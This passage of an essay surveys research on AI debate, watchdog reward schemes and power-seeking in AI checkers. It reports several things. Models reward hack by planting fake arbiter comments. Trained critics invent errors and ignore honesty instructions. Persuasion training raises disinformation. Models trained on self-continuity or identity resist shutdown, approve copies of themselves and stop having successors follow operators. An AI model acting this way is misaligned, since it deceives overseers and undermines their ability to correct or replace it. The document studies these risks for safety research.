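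Carro and colleagues then ran a larger study with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar technical subjects such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, with one true claim in each pair. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. Among the roughly 90 people who, working alone, judged one of these debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one claim, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

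That is decent evidence that an opponent helps people, though the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. The score isn't high either, since guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI arbiters did worse. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate moved it further from the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when given the same instruction. In practice the arbiter will often be a model, because AI training needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

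Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker arbiter on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles, where a program can check the answers. They scored each arbiter on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. In three pairings, arbiters who heard from a critic as well as the proposer scored about 14 to 16 points higher than those who heard from the proposer alone, although the gain in one of these pairings fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

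For debate to succeed, the critic had to be better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the arbiter had to check what the critic said. Where debate failed, the arbiters did much less checking once a critic had spoken and treated its opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. The follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a set of mathematics problems and emphasizes the need for a minimum level of ability in the arbiter.

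The critic in these experiments was free to agree with the proposer. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so one independent critique supplied nearly all the benefit. That benefit seems to have come from a capable second opinion that the arbiter could verify, such as an input that makes a piece of code fail. A designer who needs only such an opinion does not have to build a rival, ambitious or otherwise.

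### Training models to win

Irving and his co-authors conceived debate as a training method, but until recently there was little evidence that it worked as one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. A 2023 attempt had failed to show a significant increase in accuracy.

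*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most informative test so far. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. As "Alice" the model solved a problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour and Bob's was the remaining share, so a vote of six to two gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

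When Alice trained without Bob, it learned to fool the arbiter by adding passages to its solutions that were written to look like the arbiter's comments. By 30% of the way through training, it did something like this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed close to its peak as training went on. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and therefore when to stop training.

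Bob's instructions are the part of this experiment most relevant to the objection. One version of the prompt told Bob that its "primary duty is to the truth" and that it should confirm correct solutions. Another asked for the strongest possible evidence against Alice. After training, both versions of Bob behaved the same way. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end it seldom did. It pointed out steps Alice had really skipped and also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

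So a reward of 1 − *r* was enough to turn even a model instructed to be fair into a committed opponent. This supports the reply, since that reward doesn't refer to Bob's power or position. But the same reward also overrode an explicit instruction to be honest, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants an honest checker.

Two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accept this result in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may lie, and they would still consider the debate to be working properly, because they keep only Alice's first answer when training is over and discard everything else. A checker that watches a working system is different because people will act on its reports. Evidence that debate trains a good Alice is therefore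 little help in judging whether Bob would make a good auditor.

Bob's critiques also had a length limit of between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. The limit prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to fool the arbiter unless the rules restrain it.

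They also tried rewarding Bob for honesty directly, using the answer key to reward it whenever the arbiter reached the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. Bob improved only slowly. When they rewarded it only for classifying Alice's answers as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so the difficult part was persuading a weak arbiter of the truth. That difficulty is evidence against the simplest alternative to rivalry, which is to tell a checker to be accurate and reward it when it succeeds.

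It remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic to win. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic they didn't train was no better than none, and concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Without retraining any models, it sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated stronger players by favouring the solutions and critiques that the arbiter scored best for each side. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic undid the loss of accuracy, but selecting the critiques that most helped the critic win made no measurable difference.

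Arcadia's main experiment covered only 28 questions, and choosing among samples applies much weaker optimisation pressure than a long training run. If its result holds up, designers could get most of the benefit by just asking a model to criticise. If Kenton and colleagues are right, designers have to train the critic to win, and then they need to know how else that training changes it.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a newer form of debate designed to deal with buried errors. A model called the prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the one it thinks the estimator has most misjudged, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, honest provers do better than dishonest ones. In the experiment, the models ended up either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or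 producing exchanges with no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. But they used a very small model, with about a billion parameters, so a more capable one might do better.

Lechner and colleagues raise doubts about rivalry itself. They study debaters who have to learn from the verdicts what the arbiter will accept. They prove that for some problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, whereas debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperative opponent still raises objections, but does so to lead the arbiter to the correct verdict. The proof relies on specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that cooperation is usually better.

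### Rewarding watchdogs for accurate reports

Debate is a way to check answers, and checking conduct needs a different reward rule. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sketches one. The paper discusses how a developer could make a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its appendix on "coup-proofing" borrows from the methods governments use to make coups difficult. Some AI systems act as workers, and others as watchdogs over the workers and one another. A watchdog receives a reward for convincingly showing that another system attempted something unacceptable, and a penalty for an invalid or unjustified report.

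On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives a related reason for rewarding auditors differently from the systems they audit. The audited system looks for any answer that people will rate highly, while the auditor looks for signs that a highly rated answer is misleading. To mislead people undetected, the audited system then has to deceive an auditor that may be much like itself, which could be harder to learn than deceiving a person.

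Some arithmetic shows what the watchdog scheme requires. Let *R* be the reward for a report that the arbiter upholds, *F* the penalty for one that it rejects, and *q* the chance that it upholds a true report. If silence earns nothing, a watchdog that has seen real wrongdoing gains by reporting it when

*qR* > (1 − *q*)*F*

Suppose *R* = 10 and *F* = 20. If the arbiter upholds 90% of true reports, the expected gain from a true report is 9 and the expected loss is 2, so the watchdog gains by reporting. If the arbiter upholds only 60%, the expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 8, so the watchdog does better to withhold even a true report.

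A smaller penalty would bring the watchdog back, but it would also make false accusations more attractive. If the arbiter upholds a false report with probability *f*, making one pays when *fR* > (1 − *f*)*F*. Both kinds of report therefore face the same threshold, *F*/(*R* + *F*). The scheme works only if true reports succeed more often than the threshold and false ones less often. Here is what happens when the arbiter upholds 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones, with *R* fixed at 10:

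| Penalty *F* | Success rate needed | True report (gain v. loss) | False report (gain v. loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | Doesn't pay (6 v. 8) | Doesn't pay (4 v. 12) |
| 10 | 50% | Pays (6 v. 4) | Doesn't pay (4 v. 6) |
| 5 | 33% | Pays (6 v. 2) | Pays (4 v. 3) |

A mediocre arbiter can be good enough if the developer sets the penalty correctly. But the developer has to know roughly how often the arbiter makes each kind of mistake, and training can change those rates. Bob learned to make bad objections more convincing, which raises *f*. If *f* rises to *q*, no penalty will separate true reports from false ones.

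A watchdog also has only a weak incentive to search when violations are rare. If the arbiter upholds 90% of true reports, a watchdog with these rewards earns an average of 7 points for each real violation it reports. If it finds a violation in one search out of a hundred, each search earns an average of 0.07 points, and almost any other way of earning reward will look better. Developers could address this by giving the watchdog nothing else to do or by planting violations for it to find.

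Clymer and colleagues name two potential problems with their scheme. Watchdogs and workers might coordinate to obtain higher rewards, and the human evaluators who act as arbiters have to verify accusations reliably. How hard verification is depends on the accusation. If a watchdog reports a security hole, it can demonstrate the hole and an engineer can repeat the demonstration, but it may have no comparable evidence that a worker secretly intends to sabotage a project next year.

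Each mistake an arbiter makes in training can also cause many mistakes by the learner. In ordinary machine learning with some wrong labels, the best methods eventually make errors about as often as the labels are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can do much worse. For any whole number *d* above 1, there are problems on which the learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the arbiter is flawless, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* × *k*. This too is a worst case, but it means that an arbiter who is right 95% of the time won't necessarily produce a model that is right 95% of the time.

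### Wanting the reward and nothing larger

The reply also assumes that the checker doesn't care much more about something else than about its assigned reward, since otherwise the reward wouldn't control it. Clymer and colleagues make this assumption explicit with what they call a signal maximizer, a system that tries to maximise a number it can observe. In their example, the number runs from 0 to 1. A system that behaves acceptably gets at least 0.9, with a little more for completing its task, and a system caught attempting something unacceptable gets 0. If the system cares only about the next reward, the most it can get from misconduct is 1, so misconduct is worth trying only if the chance of being caught is below 10%.

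That calculation would change if the system also wanted power and valued a successful grab for it at 100 on the same scale. The developer would then have to catch more than 99% of attempts to deter it. An assigned objective is attractive because a small, bounded reward is enough to outweigh the temptation, and training the checker to be ambitious would remove that advantage.

But developers need grounds for believing that the system pursues only the reward. Good performance in training isn't enough, since a system with larger aims could also collect the reward for as long as doing so served those aims. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that showing this takes a separate argument about how the system will behave. They think it might be easier to train a system to maximise a signal than to behave well, because a developer can specify a signal exactly but not good behaviour. They rate the resulting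 case for safety as at most moderately strong.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton make a similar assumption. They write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They expect the models to do so because they begin with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and train them in a way meant to prevent collusion from starting.

A little evidence suggests that training for an assigned reward can displace a conflicting aim. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and then trained it as before. Alice's accuracy was much lower at first, and it sometimes revealed that it was trying to mislead the arbiter. By the end of training it ignored the instruction and reached about its usual peak accuracy. When the arbiter was very weak and Bob was also instructed to mislead, Alice still recovered, but Bob kept inventing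 errors that the arbiter accepted. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the conflicting aim came from a prompt. They leave models that acquire such an aim in training to future work.

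## What training to compete or to defend itself does to a model

Premise 5 of the objection is that a checker trained to be ambitious in its contest with the system it checks will also be ambitious outside it. Training a model to win can change how it behaves during the contest, as it did with the debate critic that stopped conceding. The premise predicts that the checker's behavior will also change elsewhere, for instance when an operator wants to replace it or offers it access that its job doesn't require.

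Researchers don't seem to have tested the premise directly, by training a model to want power over one rival and then observing it in unrelated situations. But they have trained models to win contests and to argue for their own survival, and have measured some of the other effects of that training.

### Training to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They had real product descriptions, biographies and articles to work from, and instructions to stay truthful. One round of training went like this:

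1. The model wrote two versions of a message.
2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the two versions and chose one.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards.)

In a second form of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

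The trained models generally beat the untrained ones. After the second form of training, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, and human participants also preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for harmful content in messages about products, candidates and news stories that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

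| Measure | Model | Before | Trained on winners | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
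| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The rates rose in nine of the ten rows. Some of the relative changes sound alarming because the starting rates were tiny. Qwen's 189% increase in social media disinformation means about 49 posts in 1,024 instead of 17. Its 57% increase in sales misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches, and its share of wins rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the fabrications were also small. In one post, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the article to 80.

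In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the model's win rate rose by about 2.4 points, so it didn't have to invent more to win. El and Zou don't explain this. One guess is that training pulled both models towards whatever this audience liked, because Llama's disinformation rate started well above Qwen's and finished fairly close to it.

The results are good evidence that a model can pick up dishonest habits within a contest, even against its instructions. They do not show whether the habits carry over to other work, because the test messages were of the same kind as those in training. The contest was also mild, since each model competed in training against its own second draft. Similar habits might therefore develop whenever developers train a model on the answers people like best.

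### Training one model to attack and defend

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made their models safer by training them in a much more hostile contest. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewords it to make the defender misjudge it. The defender then answers. Both can reason privately before they write.

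The arbiter, a separate model called WildGuard, decides whether the reworded request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses reward for giving harmful answers. The attacker wins when the defender gets these wrong, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

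Liu and colleagues prove a result about a simpler version of the game. The arbiter gives each exchange a score *r* between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. An unsafe answer scores below 0 and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. Suppose the players reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. Then for every request *a*, the defender's answer *d*(*a*) satisfies

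*r*(*a*, *d*(*a*)) ≥ 0

At equilibrium, no request can lead to a score below 0, because the attacker could keep sending it and the defender would then do better by refusing. This guarantee depends on how accurately the arbiter judges harm, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

After training, attacks succeeded much less often, but some still worked. The headline 95% reduction appears to come from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For disguised requests in the same test it fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, and on a harder collection from 67.5% to 21.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 88% to 80% against an outside attacker that could keep trying over several turns.

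Training against an opponent that was also learning seems to have helped the defender. Before training, attacks from the harder collection succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 74.2% of the time. Training it only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Training a checker against a rival that also learns might therefore make it search more widely for faults.

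The same network learned both the attacker's and the defender's role. Practising provoking harmful answers made the model less likely to give them, which counts against the view that a hostile role always takes over the whole model. But the training also rewarded safe behaviour in the defender's role throughout, which helped keep the two roles separate. The experiment included tests of general ability and conversation, but it doesn't otherwise show how the model behaves outside the two roles.

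### How much the arbiter explains

The two experiments differ most obviously in what the arbiter rewarded. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, the audience saw the messages but not the facts behind them, so it could reward an invented detail but could not reliably punish one. WildGuard, the arbiter in Self-RedTeam, checked for harm directly. Self-RedTeam measured roughly the behaviour it had rewarded, while *Moloch's Bargain* measured a side effect.

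This makes the results compatible, but it doesn't prove that the arbiter was responsible, since the two studies also used different tasks and training methods. An appendix to *Moloch's Bargain* provides better evidence because it changed only the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, income and education, but without a life story. The trained models still won more often. Harmful content increased in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and measure, compared with 18 of 20 for the original audience.

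Election disinformation rose by an average of 25.4% with the first audience but did not rise on average with the second. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose by 22.1% with the first and fell by 5.7% with the second. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both. Many of these rates are low and vary from run to run, so the individual figures are unreliable, but they suggest that a model can learn different habits from the same contest depending on who judges it. A checker rewarded for finding faults an engineer can reproduce should pick up fewer bad habits than one rewarded for sounding convincing.

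Neither study measured a desire for power, so both would probably have missed it if training had made a model power-seeking. A model that exaggerates a death toll has learned what its audience likes, but this is not evidence that it wants an audience. In Self-RedTeam, a successful attacker gets no resources or position afterwards.

### Giving a model a reason to stay

Unlike these contestants, Madison's officials have a position they want to keep. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a model to want something similar. They were studying whether a behaviour spreads further when the training examples include a reason for it.

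Their simplest test used a formatting habit. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training example began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. A sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised the figure, from 10.3% to 62.5%, so part of the effect has no clear explanation.

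They then trained another small Qwen model to value its own continued operation. The training material had three answers to each of 454 questions, many of them about shutting down or replacing AI systems. In the original answers, written by GPT-4.1, the assistant argued for carrying on but accepted that humans had the final say. In the rewritten answers, it gave more explicit first-person reasons. The "stripped" answers left out the first-person preference but kept the same advice and many of the practical arguments. For example, when asked whether it wants to keep answering questions in future, the assistant says in the rewritten answer that it does and that it strongly values continuity. In the stripped answer, it says only that continuing would be useful.

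An auditor model then talked to each trained model for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios about events such as shutdown, replacement and loss of access. A judge scored the conversations from 1, for no sign of self-protection, to 10, for persistent and strategic resistance. The model trained on the most explicit first-person reasons had the highest average score. In a follow-up run, models trained on such reasons from two other writers averaged 7.6 and 7.7, which on the judge's scale falls between clear attempts to delay a shutdown and persistent resistance.

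One conversation that scored 8 took place at a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running. It didn't deceive anyone or refuse to cooperate.

This partly supports premise 5. A model trained on single questions later argued for itself in longer and more realistic tasks, and did so more strongly when the training gave it a personal stake. But the training and the tasks covered the same subject, and De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether a model that argues against its own shutdown also tries to acquire money or access. The stripped answers also contained many reasons for keeping the system on, so the comparison can't show how far the behaviour would have spread without them.

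Even so, the result should worry a designer who wants to copy Madison closely, because the obvious way to give a model a personal interest in its role is to train it on material like the rewritten answers.

### Telling a model what it is

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it, leaving out reasons and wishes. One version of each model learned that it is its weights, the numbers that make up the network. Each of the others learned that it is a running process, a family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues explained when a self of that kind ends. A separate model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, plans or values.

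The researchers then gave the models scenarios in which an operator proposed to end one of these things and left the decision to the model. The alternative would do the job equally well. When the proposal would end whatever a version identified with, that version refused 8 to 52 percentage points more often than an untrained model. In other scenarios, the researchers asked the model whether the operator could shut it down and hand its work to a replacement, or make an extra copy of it.

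| What the model learned that it is | Rise in refusals to end it | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | – | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 45 points | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| A running process | 52 points | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| A model family | 27 points | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| A goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% | 43% |
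| A set of preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% | 45% |

The resistance was fairly specific to what the model identified with. Models that identified with their weights, for instance, objected to having them deleted but usually accepted a shutdown if an identical copy would carry on. When a proposal would end something the model did not identify with, refusals became less common in 14 of 20 cases. Hao and Ho conclude that the training redirected resistance instead of raising it overall, which counts against the broadest reading of premise 5.

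The results on copying are less reassuring. Approval of copying rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% in the four versions whose "self" can exist in several places at once, even though nothing in the dialogues suggested that more copies would be better and the copy in the scenario would do no useful work. Training also changed how the models chose to set up a successor. Untrained models had it follow the operator in 96% of their answers. The versions that identified with a family, a goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46%, and trained the successor as a continuation of themselves about as often.

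All of these were choices between fixed options in imaginary situations, and a model with real access might act differently. The operator had asked for the model's approval, so a refusal wasn't disobedience. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. One of the untrained models declined to answer so often that some of its starting rates are based on nine responses.

Any checker needs a description of its job, and these results suggest that a description can cause trouble even if it doesn't mention power. A designer might not notice that "you are the auditor of this system" gives the model an identity, while "your task is to audit this system" only gives it a task. The study didn't include a model that identified with an office, which would have matched Madison's plan most closely. Of the identities tested, a goal looks best if people may need to replace the checker, and a running process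 looks worst. But even the models that identified with a goal approved copies of themselves nearly three times as often as untrained ones.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Developers can make a trained behaviour spread less by asking for it during training. In the method described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

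In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the answer less surprising. Training raises the probability *p* that the model gives the example answer, and −ln *p* is a common measure of how much room is left for improvement. Suppose a model would give a certain Spanish answer with probability 0.01 normally and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. The measure is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the instruction leaves so little to correct, training has much less effect on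 what the model does by default.

The method also works on more serious behaviour. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples. When tested without the instruction, the trained model still wrote insecure code, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Telling the model only that it writes code for users had no such effect, so the instruction has to describe the behaviour the developer wants to contain.

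### When the behaviour comes back

The containment can fail when a prompt resembles the training. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some instructions brought the wider misbehaviour back. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest answers to everything else. When they later asked it about other subjects with the same instruction in place, about 22% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and about 12% if it had trained on its own.

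Another of their experiments is closer to training a model to play a rival, because the instruction was about roleplaying. The training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without an added instruction called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same distinctive format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they removed the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, but when they restored it, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also adopted the Hitler persona when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the results varied widely between models.

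Mixing bad examples with harmless ones can hide a behaviour in the same way. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when an instruction asked for a coding format. A checker that learned rivalry alongside a lot of harmless work might therefore pass an ordinary safety test and still behave badly in a situation that looks like a contest.

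The problem may be smaller in the training that companies actually use. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90% by asking for cheating during training. They note that Anthropic's models probably learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and that Anthropic tested them without the training instruction. In their own trivia experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on examples with written reasoning left 3.1% of answers misaligned under the training instruction, compared with 18.4% in an earlier setup without written reasoning. They also suspect that cheating on a coding task is less closely linked to bad character than writing insecure code is, which would make it easier to contain.

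O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine the bad behaviour more clearly to one context. Before the usual post-training, they trained a model on documents about a special context identified by an invented word. The documents said that AI systems may behave badly in that context but behave well outside it. They then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the invented word in its instructions. A developer can prevent a model from writing such a word, so it can't put itself into the special context.

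Without the invented word, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same instructions but without the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. However, ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, and the new method was unreliable on a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Instructions like those used in training again brought back some of the misbehaviour, even without the word.

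### Rivalry as a role

A developer could inoculate a checker by training it under an instruction such as "you are playing a fierce critic who badly wants to win". If this worked as it did with insecure code, the model would keep its skill at finding faults but lose most of its competitiveness outside the role. Marks and colleagues' comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play would then fit.

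Inoculation helps when the training instruction is absent, but a working checker is almost always acting as a critic, and its instructions will probably say so. It would therefore usually operate under roughly the conditions that brought misbehaviour back in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Inoculation is better suited to debate training in which developers discard the critic and keep only the model that answers questions. It could also suit a general-purpose model that occasionally works as a critic.

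Contests also arise elsewhere. A checker might have to negotiate over computing time or answer questions from a second checker auditing it, and both resemble the contest in which it learned to win. Instructing it not to compete might not help, since some models took on a Hitler persona even when told not to adopt unexpected characters.

On the other hand, criticism is respectable work, and the text that models learn from is full of lawyers and reviewers who oppose other people professionally without wanting to rule them. Training a model to find faults may therefore imply much less about its character than training it to write insecure code does, and training it to compete for a score might affect its other behavior very little, even without inoculation. This is a guess, but researchers could test it fairly cheaply. They could train copies of one model to find faults, give some of them a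 personal reason to keep that job, and then test all the copies in scenarios about shutdown and spare resources, both with and without the checker's working instructions.

The tests would also need to be repeated after any later training. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model whose earlier training had made it less likely to kill someone or smuggle out its own weights in test scenarios, and fine-tuned it on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement. A second model, which had also been trained beforehand on documents about the desired outlook, lost 39%. They ran each case only once, but a checker model could similarly lose some of its restraint when its developer updates it for another purpose.

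In the meantime, a developer who wants a critic to work hard can tell it that users depend on the code being right, and doesn't need to tell it that its own position depends on winning. The 36 shutdown scenarios suggest that a personal reason like that would affect much more than the critic's behavior in the contest.

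## Whether an assigned objective leads to power-seeking anyway

A checker may seek power even if nobody has given it a reason to value its own position. Suppose a company assigns a checker to find faults in its software. Reading every engineer's messages, running on more computers and staying switched on are not part of that objective, but they would all help the checker find more faults. If capable systems pursue whatever helps them meet their objectives, then not training a checker to be ambitious won't prevent it from seeking power.

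The most serious challenge to the reply that a check needs only competence and an assigned objective is that such a system may seek power anyway. But this doesn't simply restore the original objection. If any competent system seeks power, an ambitious checker may be only somewhat worse than an ordinary one, and checkers are needed more because the systems they check would be dangerous too.

### Why power might help with almost any goal

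In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, including drives to survive and to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He claimed that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. His second claim, known as instrumental convergence, was that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list included self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better technology and more resources.

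The usual examples start from harmless goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a system that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Sceptics replied that people were projecting human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between the states of a simple world and receives a reward in each one. A reward function gives the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

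### A fork with three outcomes

In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to outcome A or right to a room where it can choose between outcomes B and C. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we assign each outcome a value independently and at random.

Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the right branch, which offers two of them, is best two times in three. If it offered *n* outcomes instead, it would be best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). So if A is being shut down and the right branch offers 99 other outcomes, shutdown is best only one time in a hundred.

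The argument also works without any randomness. Take any three values, such as 5, 2 and 1, and hand them out in every possible way:

| A | B | C | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Right |

Whenever a reward function favours the left branch, swapping the rewards of A and B produces one that favours the right, so at least half of the ways to assign the rewards favour the right branch. Turner and colleagues prove that the same is true in any world where one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers and the agent can't reach either by another route.

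They call this power-seeking because they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over many reward functions, the most that an agent could earn from a given state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

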